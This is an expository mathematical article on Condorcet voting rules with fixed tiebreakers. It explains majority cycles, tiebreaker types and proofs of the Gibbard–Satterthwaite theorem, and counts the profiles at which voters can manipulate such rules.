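# Condorcet Voting Rules with Fixed Tiebreakers and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem

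## Rankings, Condorcet winners and tiebreakers

A voting rule picks a winner from the voters' ballots. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, argued that the winner should be the candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Sometimes no candidate does, so a rule that follows Condorcet's principle needs a tiebreaker. Such a rule is also subject to a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the early 1970s: with three or more candidates, every voting rule except a few trivial ones sometimes rewards a voter for lying about her preferences.

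Fixing a tiebreaker before the vote does not exempt a Condorcet rule from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, whichever tiebreaker is chosen. It is more useful to compare how much manipulation each rule still allows.

A mathematics textbook from Macmillan lists a fixed ordering of the candidates among the obvious repairs, just before stating that "any such attempt is doomed". The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem only separates rules that never reward lying from rules that sometimes do. Nearly every rule sometimes does, so the theorem is little help in choosing one. Researchers have therefore turned to measuring how vulnerable rules are to lying. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, compares rules by the share of elections in which some group of voters could gain by lying. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*,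 count how many extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need to do as well as she could with her best lie.

### From ballots to majorities

A *ranking* is an order of all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. There are m! possible rankings of m candidates, so three candidates have six. A *profile* is a list with one ranking for each voter. The true profile lists the voters' real preferences, and the reported profile lists the ballots they submit. The two differ if any voter lies.

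The margin of candidate x over candidate y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. Candidate x beats y if this margin is positive. A margin can be zero only when the number of voters is even, and any nonzero margin is then at least two in absolute value.

A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate in this way. There is never more than one, since two of them would have to beat each other. Foley and Maskin (2025) give an example with candidates called Red, Purple and Blue:

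| Share of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | Red, Purple, Blue |
| 25% | Purple, Red, Blue |
| 30% | Blue, Purple, Red |

Purple beats Red with 55% and Blue with 70%, so Purple is the Condorcet winner. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, elects Red with 45%. Instant-runoff voting, which drops the candidate with the fewest first places and recounts, also elects Red, because it drops Purple first and Red then beats Blue.

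Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, argue for electing the Condorcet winner, here Purple, on grounds of stability. If any other candidate takes office, a majority of voters prefer the Condorcet winner and could act together to overturn the result. Here 55% of voters would agree to replace Red with Purple.

A *Condorcet extension* is a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The definition puts no limit on what the rule does at other profiles, so there are dozens of Condorcet extensions, which can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner.

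A rule is *resolute* if it selects exactly one winner at every profile, without using chance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns resolute rules. Many Condorcet extensions, in their textbook form, return two or more candidates at some profiles, and a fixed tiebreaker makes them resolute.

### A majority cycle

The smallest example of an electorate without a Condorcet winner has three voters and three candidates. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, use it to introduce the whole problem:

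| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | a | b | c |
| Middle | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. This is a *majority cycle*, and it occurs even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate to the winner, so no choice is stable in the sense that made Purple attractive.

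Three voters and three candidates allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and 12 of them contain a cycle. The other 204 have a Condorcet winner, whom every Condorcet extension elects. Cycles appear to be rarer in practice. Foley and Maskin report on 185 American ranked-ballot elections between 2002 and 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first places. All but two had a Condorcet winner, as did all but one of 155 comparable elections in New South Wales. As Foley and Maskin point out, though, none of these elections used a Condorcet rule. Voters who knew that a cycle would trigger a tiebreaker might have filled in their ballots differently.

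Condorcet knew about cycles and, for three candidates, proposed dropping the majority with the smallest margin and following the other two. Many modern rules do the same with three candidates, as Brandt and colleagues show. His proposal gives no answer for the three voters above, because all three margins are equal.

### Even splits and cycles

In this setting, "tiebreaker" can mean a way of settling either an even split between two candidates or a majority cycle, which can occur even when no two candidates are tied.

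Ties between two candidates can occur only when the number of voters is even. Suppose a fourth voter with the ranking a b c joins the three in the table. Then a beats b three to one, b beats c three to one, and a and c tie two to two. Candidate a loses to nobody but is not a Condorcet winner, because she does not beat c.

A simple remedy is to fix a ranking of the candidates before the vote and count it as one extra ballot. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) defines a tie-breaking Condorcet rule in this way. With an even number of voters, every majority has a margin of at least two, so the extra ballot cannot reverse one. It settles every even split, but cycles can still occur. If the fixed ranking is a b c, then a beats c by three to two and becomes the Condorcet winner. If it is c b a, then c beats a by three to two, which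 produces a cycle because a still beats b and b still beats c.

The extra ballot also does not let a voter gain by misreporting her ranking, as long as the ballots, including the extra one, produce a Condorcet winner both before and after she changes hers. It acts like one more voter whose ranking is fixed, making the number of voters odd.

In the three-voter cycle, each pairwise comparison has a clear majority, so any tiebreaker that picks a winner has to override one of those majorities. Tiebreakers can also give voters a reason to misreport their rankings. A voter who prefers the tiebreaker's choice to the Condorcet winner has a reason to report a ranking that produces a cycle. If a cycle already exists, a voter who dislikes the tiebreaker's choice may be able to break the cycle by reporting a different ranking.

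### Kinds of tiebreaker

No resolute rule can treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, as the three-voter cycle shows. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. A rule that treats all voters alike must then elect the same letter as before, but a rule that treats all candidates alike must elect the renamed winner, which is a different letter. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, make the same point with an electorate that divides evenly between two candidates. The kinds of tiebreaker differ largely in which voters or candidates they favour.

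The simplest tiebreaker is a default candidate named in advance, such as the incumbent or the status quo. The *fixed-default rule* elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the default otherwise. This rule can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks last. For example, if we add a candidate d whom all three voters in the table rank last and make d the default, the majorities among a, b and c still form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner and the rule elects d.

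Electing the member of the Smith set who comes first in a fixed order of candidates avoids this. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of candidates each of whom beats every candidate outside the group. Such a group always exists, because the set of all candidates qualifies. There is only one smallest group, because if two qualifying groups each had a member the other lacked, those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible. If there is a Condorcet winner, she is the only member of the Smith set. In the example with d, the Smith set is a, b and c, so the rule elects whichever of them comes first in the fixed order.

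A tiebreaker can also favour a voter rather than a candidate, by electing the candidate in the Smith set whom one designated voter, perhaps the chair, ranks highest. Brandt and Lederer mention two real cases in which people act as tiebreakers. The US Vice President breaks ties in the Senate, and the House of Representatives chooses among the top three presidential candidates when none has an absolute majority.

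A tiebreaker based on scores looks less arbitrary. Under the Borda count with three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. *Black's rule*, named after the economist Duncan Black, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the candidate with the most Borda points if not. Any voting rule can serve as the fallback in this way, and *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) calls the resulting rule "condorcified". The formula is fixed before the vote, but the candidate it favours depends on the ballots. The choice of formula can change the winner. Foley and Maskin work through a cycle in which 35% of voters rank x y z, 34% rank y z x and 31% rank z x y. Per hundred voters, y has 103 Borda points, x has 101 and z has 96, so Black's rule elects y. The minimax rule, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, picks x, who loses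 to z by 65 to 35, while y and z suffer heavier defeats.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, complete Condorcet's method by drawing a random member of the Smith set when no Condorcet winner exists. This lottery treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, but the rule is no longer resolute.

Applied to the three voters in the cycle, these tiebreakers give the following results:

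| Tiebreaker | Winner | Who gets the favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default candidate a | a | a candidate |
| Fixed order b, c, a on the Smith set | b | a candidate |
| Favourite of voter 3 | c | a voter |
| Borda score (Black's rule) | none yet: each candidate has three points | depends on a further tiebreaker |
| Lottery over the Smith set | a, b or c with equal chances | nobody |

The scores in the Borda row can tie, so a resolute version of Black's rule also needs a default, an order or a designated voter to break ties.

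Voters normally know the tiebreaker beforehand, so they can take it into account when deciding how to fill in their ballots. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulates elections with tiebreaking scores that do not depend on the ballots and that voters and candidates know before the election.

### Lying alone and lying together

Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, define manipulation for both individuals and coalitions. In each case, all other voters report their true rankings. A single voter can manipulate if some false ranking gives her a winner she truly prefers to the winner under honest voting. A coalition can manipulate if its members can change their ballots together so that every member truly prefers the new winner to the winner under honest voting. The members need not have the same ranking.

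A rule is *strategyproof* if no single voter can manipulate it at any profile. A rule fails this test if even one voter can gain by misreporting her ranking at one profile, even if that profile is unlikely and she could never know that it had occurred. Resisting manipulation by coalitions is a stronger requirement, because a single voter counts as a coalition of one, and a group may be able to manipulate a rule when none of its members could do so alone.

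Most of the lies that matter for Condorcet rules take one of two forms, which Green-Armytage's simulations track separately. *Burying* means ranking a strong rival below its true position so that it loses a pairwise contest. For example, a voter whose true ranking is a > b > c might report a > c > b to hurt b. *Compromising* means ranking an acceptable candidate above its true position so that a worse one does not win. The same voter might report b > a > c to keep c from winning.

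## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says and why it is true

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe three voters who choose among a, b and c by plurality, with ties going to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3's true ranking is c > b > a. If everyone votes honestly, each candidate gets one first place and the tiebreaker elects a, whom voter 3 likes least. If voter 3 ranks b first instead, b wins with two first places, so she gets a better result by misreporting her ranking.

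A different rule might remove this opportunity for manipulation, but by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no acceptable rule removes every such opportunity. Stating the theorem requires two more definitions. A rule is *onto* if every candidate wins at some profile. It is *dictatorial* if there is one voter whose favourite wins at every profile.

> If there are at least three candidates and voters may submit any ranking, then every resolute rule that is onto and strategyproof is dictatorial.

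Conitzer and Walsh give an equivalent statement, that under these conditions a resolute rule has a dictator, a candidate who can never win, or a voter who can manipulate it.

For three voters and three candidates, a resolute rule assigns one of three winners to each of the 216 profiles. That makes 3^216 possible rules, a number with 104 digits. Only the three dictatorships, one for each voter, are both onto and strategyproof.

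### Rules that survive when a condition is dropped

With only two candidates, majority vote among an odd number of voters is onto, strategyproof and not dictatorial. A voter who prefers a can lie only by voting for b, which never helps a. The same reasoning applies to a rule that elects a if she gets at least two thirds of the votes and b otherwise.

With more than two candidates, a rule can stay strategyproof by ignoring all but two of them. Suppose voters rank five candidates, but the rule compares only a and b and elects the one a majority prefers. No voter can gain by lying, for the same reason as before. But c can never win, even if every voter ranks c first, so the rule is not onto. A rule that always elects a is trivially strategyproof.

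With three voters and three candidates, there are 57 strategyproof rules that are not onto. Three of them ignore the votes and always elect a fixed candidate, one rule for each candidate. Each of the other 54 chooses between two fixed candidates, and there are 18 such rules for each of the three pairs.

A dictatorship is onto and strategyproof with any number of candidates, because the dictator gets her favourite by voting honestly and nobody else's ballot has any effect. Together with the theorem, this means that a resolute rule on three or more candidates is dictatorial if and only if it is onto and strategyproof.

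The theorem's conclusion can also be avoided by limiting the rankings that voters can have. Suppose the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and each voter, comparing two candidates on the same side of her favourite, prefers the nearer one. Such rankings are called *single-peaked*. If the number of voters is odd, a rule can order them by their favourites and elect the middle voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the winner can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of the winner, which moves the result further from her true favourite. This rule is onto, strategyproof and not dictatorial, but its strategyproofness depends on voters really having single-peaked preferences. Conitzer and Walsh point out that an election official who rejected all ballots that were not single-peaked would just force some voters to lie.

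The theorem also assumes a resolute rule. Lotteries and rules that may name several winners need theorems of their own.

### From strategyproofness to monotonicity

The argument here follows Reny (2001), *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which gives a short proof that relies on no earlier theorem. Suppose a resolute rule is onto and strategyproof, with at least three candidates, any number of voters and no limit on the rankings they may submit. We need to find a voter whose favourite always wins.

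The proof first replaces strategyproofness, which concerns what voters want, with a condition on ballots alone. Suppose a wins at some profile, and voters then change their ballots so that each still ranks a above every candidate she ranked below a before. A rule is *monotonic* if a must still win after every such change.

This condition is stronger than what many people call "monotonic", which is only that moving the winner up a ballot and changing nothing else never makes her lose. Plurality meets the milder condition, since an extra first place cannot hurt the winner, but it fails the strong one. When voter 3 in the opening example changes her ballot from c > b > a to b > c > a, the winner changes from a to b, even though a is last on both ballots and so has not dropped relative to any other candidate.

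To see that every strategyproof rule is monotonic, suppose candidate a wins, and one voter then changes her ballot but keeps a above everyone a was above before. Suppose this changes the winner to another candidate b. There are two cases.

- If the old ranking has b above a, then a voter whose true ranking is the old one gains by submitting the new one, because she gets b instead of a.
- If the old ranking has a above b, then so does the new one. A voter whose true ranking is the new one then gains by submitting the old one, because she gets a instead of b.

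Strategyproofness excludes both, so a still wins. If several voters change their ballots, apply the argument to one voter at a time.

The converse also holds, as *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) shows. Suppose a rule is monotonic but a voter can change the winner from x to y, whom she prefers, by lying. Consider a third ballot, her true ranking with y moved to the top. Compared with her true ranking, no candidate has moved above x, because y was already there, so x should win. Compared with the lie, no candidate has moved above y, because y is now first, so y should win. Only one candidate can win, so no such lie exists.

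### Three facts about monotonic rules

The rest of the proof uses monotonicity and three facts that follow from it.

The first is *unanimity*, meaning that a candidate wins if every voter ranks her first. Because the rule is onto, any candidate a wins at some profile. If we move a to the top of every ballot in that profile, she doesn't fall below any candidate she was ranked above, so she still wins. The same is true if we then rearrange the candidates below her, so she wins at every profile where all voters rank her first.

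Next, if every voter ranks c above b, then b does not win. If b did win, it would still win after c was moved to the top of every ballot, because c was already above b on all of them. But every voter would then rank c first, so c would win by unanimity.

Finally, if one candidate moves up on one ballot and nothing else changes, either the winner stays the same or that candidate becomes the winner. Suppose b moves up and the winner changes from a to some c other than b. Moving b back down does not raise any candidate above c, so c should still win at the original profile, but a won there.

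### Finding the pivotal voter

Let a and b be any two candidates, and suppose every voter ranks a first and b last. By unanimity, a wins. We move b up voter 1's ballot one place at a time until b is first, then do the same with voter 2's ballot, voter 3's, and so on. At the end every voter ranks b first, so b wins.

Somewhere along the way the winner changes. Since only b ever moves up, the winner can change only from a to b. It cannot change while b is still climbing towards a on a ballot, because a has lost nothing yet. So it changes at the moment when b passes a on some particular voter's ballot. Call her the *pivotal voter*. The profiles just before and just after that moment are as follows, where the dots stand for all the other candidates in some order:

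| Profile | Voters before her | Pivotal voter | Voters after her | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b > a > … | a > b > … | a > … > b | a |
| 2 | b > a > … | b > a > … | a > … > b | b |

A pivotal voter need not be a dictator. In a majority vote between two candidates, if three voters switch from a to b one at a time, b overtakes a when voter 2 switches, so voter 2 is pivotal but not a dictator. The remaining steps of the proof need a third candidate.

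### Why the pivotal voter is a dictator

The proof uses four more profiles to show that a still wins if the pivotal voter ranks her first, even when every other voter ranks her as low as possible. In Profiles 5 and 6, c is any third candidate and the dots stand for the remaining candidates.

| Profile | Voters before her | Pivotal voter | Voters after her | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
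| 3 | b > … > a | b > a > … | … > a > b | b |
| 4 | b > … > a | a > b > … | … > a > b | a |
| 5 | … > c > b > a | a > c > b > … | … > c > a > b | a |
| 6 | … > c > b > a | a > c > b > … | … > c > b > a | a |

Profile 3 is Profile 2 with candidate a moved down on every ballot except the pivotal voter's. Candidate b won in Profile 2 and is still above the same candidates on every ballot, so b still wins.

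*Profile 4.* The pivotal voter moves a back above b. Only a has moved up, so the winner is either still b or now a. Each ballot ranks b above the same candidates in Profile 4 as in Profile 1: everyone on the early ballots, everyone but a on the pivotal voter's, and nobody on the late ones. If b won at Profile 4, monotonicity would make b win at Profile 1 too, but a wins there. So a wins at Profile 4.

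*Profile 5.* We rearrange the candidates other than a so that c is above b on every ballot. Candidate a stays last on the early ballots, first on the pivotal voter's ballot, and just above b on the late ones. No candidate has moved from below a to above a on any ballot, so a still wins.

*Profile 6.* Each voter after the pivotal one swaps a and b, one voter at a time. Each swap moves only b up, so the winner is either still a or now b. But every voter ranks c above b, so b cannot win, and the winner is still a.

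In Profile 6, *a* wins even though every voter except the pivotal one ranks *a* last. Now take any profile in which the pivotal voter ranks *a* first. Changing Profile 6 into this profile moves no candidate from below *a* to above *a* on any ballot, because the other voters already ranked *a* last and the pivotal voter ranks *a* first. So *a* wins whenever the pivotal voter ranks *a* first.

The choice of a was arbitrary, so for each candidate there is a voter who can impose that candidate in this way. This must be the same voter for every candidate, because if one voter could impose a and another could impose d, a profile in which the first ranks a on top and the second ranks d on top would have two winners. So one voter always gets her favourite, and the rule is dictatorial.

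The proof uses candidate c only in Profiles 5 and 6, and this is the step that does not apply to majority vote between two candidates. With only two candidates, the late voters' switch from a to b elects b, but when every ballot ranks c above b, b cannot win.

The proof also shows why restricting voters' rankings matters. With exactly three candidates, the six profiles together use all six possible rankings. If the candidates are on a line with b in the middle, single-peaked preferences exclude the two rankings that put b last, a > c > b and c > a > b, so the argument cannot move from one profile to the next.

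### Onto, unanimous, or three possible winners

Other authors replace Reny's "onto" assumption with a different one. *Lecture 2* (Demuynck, 2026) assumes unanimity. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) assumes only that at least three candidates can win.

A rule that respects unanimity is onto, because each candidate wins when everyone ranks her first. An onto rule with at least three candidates has at least three possible winners. The theorem is therefore strongest when it assumes only that the rule has at least three possible winners. For strategyproof rules, respecting unanimity and being onto are equivalent, by the first of the three facts above.

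A rule for four candidates that never elects d shows the difference. It is neither onto nor unanimous, so the weaker versions do not apply to it, but it still has three possible winners. The conclusion also changes slightly, because the dictator of such a rule gets her favourite among the candidates who can win, who may not be her favourite overall.

The strong version follows from the onto version and a lemma that Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, lists among those in Satterthwaite's paper: under a strategyproof rule, the result depends only on the order in which voters rank the possible winners. Suppose a, b and c can win and d cannot. A voter moves d on her ballot without changing the order of a, b and c, and the winner changes from a to b. Both ballots agree on whether a is above b. If a is above b, a voter whose true ranking is the second ballot gains by submitting the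 first. If b is above a, a voter whose true ranking is the first ballot gains by submitting the second. Either way, the rule is not strategyproof.

So deleting d from every ballot gives a rule on a, b and c that is strategyproof and onto, and by the theorem that rule has a dictator. Barring candidates from winning therefore gives no protection against lying unless at most two possible winners remain. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, says that "onto" is there only to keep the statement simple. The condition makes no difference for Condorcet extensions, which are all onto because they elect any unanimous favourite.

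### From conjecture to theorem

People have long known that voters sometimes lie. Barberà and colleagues mention discussions by the Roman author Pliny the Younger and the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull. The modern theory starts with the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 studied rules that turn the voters' rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow required that the collective ranking put x above y whenever every voter prefers x to y. He also required that the collective order of x and y depend only on how the voters order x and y, a condition known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. He proved that, with three or more candidates, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions. Pairwise majority voting satisfies them without a dictator, but it does not always produce a ranking because majority preferences can form cycles.

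According to Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, the economist William Vickrey observed in 1960 that independence, together with a condition that extra support never hurts a candidate, makes a rule immune to manipulation, and he conjectured the converse. A year later the philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson wrote that "it seems unlikely" that any voting procedure never rewards strategic voting. Salles notes that they made this remark in passing, in a paper about something else. Their own result covered only what they called majority games.

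The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the conjecture in 1973 using Arrow's theorem. He built a collective ranking from a strategyproof rule. To compare x and y, he moved both to the top of every ballot, kept each voter's order between them, and put the other candidates below in a fixed order. Whichever of the two the rule then elected ranked higher. This ranking satisfies Arrow's independence condition because the altered ballots keep only the order of x and y from the original ones.

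The comparisons also cannot form a cycle. For any three candidates, move all three to the top of every ballot. One of them wins, say x. Then move z back down among the others, leaving x and y on top. No candidate passes x on any ballot, so x still wins and therefore ranks above y. By the same argument, x ranks above z. So among any three candidates, one ranks above the other two, which rules out a cycle. By Arrow's theorem, the collective ranking then has a dictator, who is also a dictator for the original rule.

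Gibbard's theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) applies to more than ranked ballots. It covers any procedure in which each participant chooses an action from some list and the combination of actions determines the outcome without chance. Gibbard called such a procedure a *game form*. The ballots could be grades, approvals or anything else. An action is *dominant* for a participant if it serves her at least as well as any other action, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard proved that if at least three outcomes are possible and every participant has a dominant action for every preference she might hold, then one participant can force any possible outcome.

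Approval voting shows what this adds. Voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A voter with the ranking a > b > c should approve a and not c, but whether she should approve b depends on the other voters. Approving b helps her if the contest is between b and c, but may make a lose if the contest is between a and b. She has no ballot that is best in all circumstances, even though neither ballot misstates her ranking and "lying" hardly describes her problem.

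The general theorem and the one about rankings are closely linked. Suppose a procedure gives every voter a dominant action, whatever their ranking. If each voter instead gives a ranking to a clerk, who carries out a dominant action for that ranking on the voter's behalf, nobody gains by giving a false ranking, so this is a strategyproof voting rule.

The clerk's rule also has the same possible outcomes as the original procedure. Suppose some actions lead to an outcome x, and everyone likes x best. We can replace these actions with the clerk's, one participant at a time. Each replacement must give the participant an outcome she likes at least as much as before, and she already has her favourite, so the outcome remains x. The clerk's rule therefore has a dictator if there are three or more possible outcomes.

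She can also force any outcome in the original procedure. Suppose the clerk acts for her with x as her favourite, the others do whatever they like, and the outcome is some other outcome y. Now suppose the others all rank y first and the clerk acts for them too. The outcome is still y, but this is a contradiction, because she is the dictator of the clerk's rule and ranks x first.

The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the theorem independently in a 1973 doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin and published it in 1975, after reading Gibbard's proof. Satterthwaite's argument works directly on voting rules, starting with one voter and three candidates and then adding voters and candidates. This requires checking a great many cases, and Eichinger notes that the published paper refers readers to the thesis for them.

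Later proofs are much shorter. Demuynck presents one by the economist Arunava Sen, which starts with the case of two voters. With three voters, suppose first that voters 1 and 2 always cast the same ballot. They then act as one voter, so by the two-voter case either the pair or voter 3 is a dictator. If it is voter 3, she is also the dictator of the full rule. If it is the pair, a further argument shows that either voter 1 or voter 2 is the dictator of the full rule.

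Ninjbat's *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) works with groups of voters instead. A group is *decisive* if a candidate wins whenever all its members rank her first. The whole electorate is decisive by unanimity. Ninjbat shows that every decisive group of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive group, so one can keep shrinking the group until a single decisive voter is left.

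Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, verified the theorem by computer, deriving it from a machine-checked proof of Arrow's theorem, and found gaps in the published literature. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves a similar impossibility for rules that treat all voters alike, respect unanimity and return a whole ranking rather than just a winner.

### How little manipulation the theorem guarantees

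The theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by misreporting at some profile. Consider a rule for three voters and three candidates that elects voter 1's favourite at every profile except one. At the exception, voter 1 ranks a > b > c, voters 2 and 3 both rank b > a > c, and the rule elects b. This rule is onto and not dictatorial, so the theorem applies. At the exceptional profile, voter 1 can report a > c > b and get a. If voter 2's true ranking is b > c > a or c > b > a, and the other two ballots match the exception, she can report b > a > c and change the winner from a to b. The same holds for voter 3. In total, some voter can manipulate this rule at 5 of the 216 profiles.

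Plurality with the alphabetical tiebreaker allows manipulation at 36 profiles. The rule with fewer manipulable profiles is almost a dictatorship, so a low count is not enough to recommend a rule.

The theorem also does not specify who gains or by how much. Under plurality with that tiebreaker, only voters who rank a last can gain by lying on their own, and the most they can get is their second choice. Voter 3 in the opening example also has to know or guess how the other two will vote. Vlek lists ignorance and integrity among the reasons voters might not use an opportunity to manipulate. Quantitative versions of the theorem, such as the one in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), put a lower limit on how often manipulation is possible under rules that differ enough from every strategyproof rule.

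## Why a Condorcet rule with a tiebreaker does not escape the theorem

A resolute rule can be strategyproof if it has a dictator, if fewer than three candidates can ever win, or if voters may submit only certain rankings. A Condorcet extension with a fixed tiebreaker allows voters to submit any ranking. With at least three voters and three candidates, it has no dictator and every candidate can win, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it is not strategyproof.

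### The conditions one by one

The rule is onto because a unanimous favourite is always the Condorcet winner.

The rule is not dictatorial because all the other voters together can outvote any one voter. Suppose there are n ≥ 3 voters, voter 1 ranks x first, and everyone else ranks y first. Then y beats each rival by at least n − 1 votes to one, so y is the Condorcet winner and voter 1 does not get her favourite. The same argument applies to every other voter, even a chair who has more power than the rest because she picks the winner whenever there is a cycle.

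Both arguments use only profiles that have a Condorcet winner, so they hold whatever the tiebreaker is.

The tiebreaker makes the rule meet the remaining condition, that it be resolute, by picking a single winner at every profile without a Condorcet winner. Without a tiebreaker, Condorcet's method has no result when a majority cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, so the theorem does not apply to it. Voters also cannot manipulate it as long as there is a Condorcet winner both before and after they lie, because no group can replace one Condorcet winner with another whom all its members prefer. With a tiebreaker, the theorem applies, so some voter can gain by lying at some profile.

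### The exception for two voters

With two voters, a candidate beats another only if both voters prefer her, so there is a Condorcet winner only when both voters have the same favourite. One Condorcet extension with a fixed tiebreaker elects the common favourite if there is one and voter 1's favourite otherwise. Nobody can manipulate this rule, but it is a dictatorship, because a common favourite is also voter 1's favourite and so voter 1's favourite always wins.

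By the theorem, the only other strategyproof tiebreaker for two voters and three or more candidates makes voter 2 the dictator. To see how another tiebreaker can be manipulated, suppose c is the default candidate and the voters rank a > b > c and b > a > c. They have no common favourite, so c wins, although both rank c last. Either voter can get her second choice by ranking the other's favourite first.

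### A direct proof for three voters and three candidates

For three voters and three candidates, we can prove the result without the general theorem. Take the majority cycle from earlier, with the candidates now called x, y and z:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | x | y | z |
| Middle | y | z | x |
| Worst | z | x | y |

Here x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. A resolute rule has to elect someone. Suppose it elects x. (If it elects y or z, the same argument works after renaming the candidates and voters.)

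Voter 1 can manipulate the outcome if her true ranking is x > z > y and the other two ballots are honest. If she votes honestly, z beats x with the votes of voters 2 and 3, and beats y with the votes of voters 1 and 3, so z is the Condorcet winner. If she buries z by reporting x > y > z, then y beats z and the ballots form the cycle in the table. The tiebreaker then elects x, her favourite.

The other opportunity arises when the ballots in the table are all honest. The rule then elects x, voter 2's last choice. If she compromises by reporting z > y > x, then z beats y as well as x and becomes the Condorcet winner, so she gets her second choice.

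The argument holds however the tiebreaker chose x, whether it was a default candidate, a fixed order, a chair or a formula based on the ballots. The Macmillan textbook uses voter 2's lie to prove a "weak version" of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Voter 1's lie also shows that voters can manipulate the rule even when the true profile has a Condorcet winner.

### Manipulation at exactly 24 of 216 profiles

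With three voters and three candidates, every resolute Condorcet extension has exactly 24 profiles at which some voter can manipulate.

A cycle occurs only if the three ballots are x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, or the reverses of these three. The voters can cast each set in six ways, which gives the 12 cycles mentioned earlier. *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?* (Veselova, 2016) also counts 12.

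At each of the 12 cycles, exactly one voter can gain by lying. In the table above, voter 1 already has her favourite, and voter 2 can gain as described. Voter 3 would gain only if z won. But voters 1 and 2 both prefer y to z, so z cannot become the Condorcet winner whatever voter 3 reports.

The other 204 profiles have a Condorcet winner. A lie can help there only if it creates a cycle, because a lie that leads to another Condorcet winner never helps. So we can take the cycle in the table, with x elected, and ask which voter could have profited by producing it with a false ballot. Each voter has five possible true rankings other than the one she reports:

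| Voter and her ballot | Her true ranking | Winner if she is honest | Does she gain when x wins instead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1: x > y > z | x > z > y | z | yes |
| | y first (2 rankings) | y | no, y is her favourite |
| | z first (2 rankings) | z | no, z is her favourite |
| Voter 2: y > z > x | x above z (3 rankings) | x | no, x wins either way |
| | z first (2 rankings) | z | no, z is her favourite |
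| Voter 3: z > x > y | x first (2 rankings) | x | no, x wins either way |
| | y above x (3 rankings) | y | no, she prefers y to x |

A voter has a reason to lie in only one of the 15 cases, so each cycle makes exactly one profile with a Condorcet winner manipulable.

These 12 profiles are all different because each can be turned into only one cycle by changing a single ballot. When voter 1 gains, the ballots of voters 2 and 3 belong to one set of three rankings and voter 1's true ranking belongs to the other. A cycle occurs only when the three ballots are the three rankings of one set, so only voter 1 can create one, and only by reporting the remaining ranking in voters 2 and 3's set.

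With three voters and three candidates, 24 of the 216 profiles are manipulable, which is one ninth, or about 11%. These are the 12 cycles and 12 of the profiles with a Condorcet winner. A tiebreaker can elect any of the three candidates at each cycle, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 resolute Condorcet extensions, and all of them have the same number of manipulable profiles.

The choice of tiebreaker affects who can gain. If the tiebreaker is a default candidate, each voter can gain at eight of the 24 profiles. If voter 1 is the chair and picks her favourite whenever there is a cycle, she can gain at 12 profiles and each of the others can gain at six. In all 12, the chair gains by creating a cycle that she then resolves.

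Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, reports how many profiles voters can manipulate under different rules. With three voters, three candidates and an alphabetical tiebreaker, voters can manipulate the Borda count at 51 of the 216 profiles and plurality at 36. Black's rule, a Condorcet extension, is manipulable at fewer than half as many profiles as the Borda count. Kelly also generated 50,000 rules by filling in the winners at random, and on average voters could manipulate them at about 204 profiles. The lowest number Kelly found for any non-dictatorial rule with three possible winners was five, the same as for the near-dictatorship described earlier.

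### More voters and more candidates

The direct proof extends from three voters to any larger odd number. Two added voters with opposite rankings, such as x > y > z and z > y > x, cancel out in every pairwise contest, so all the margins stay the same. However many such pairs are added, the cycle remains and one voter can still create or break it. The tiebreaker may elect a different candidate in the larger electorate, but one of the three original voters ranks that candidate first and another ranks her last, so the same two lies work.

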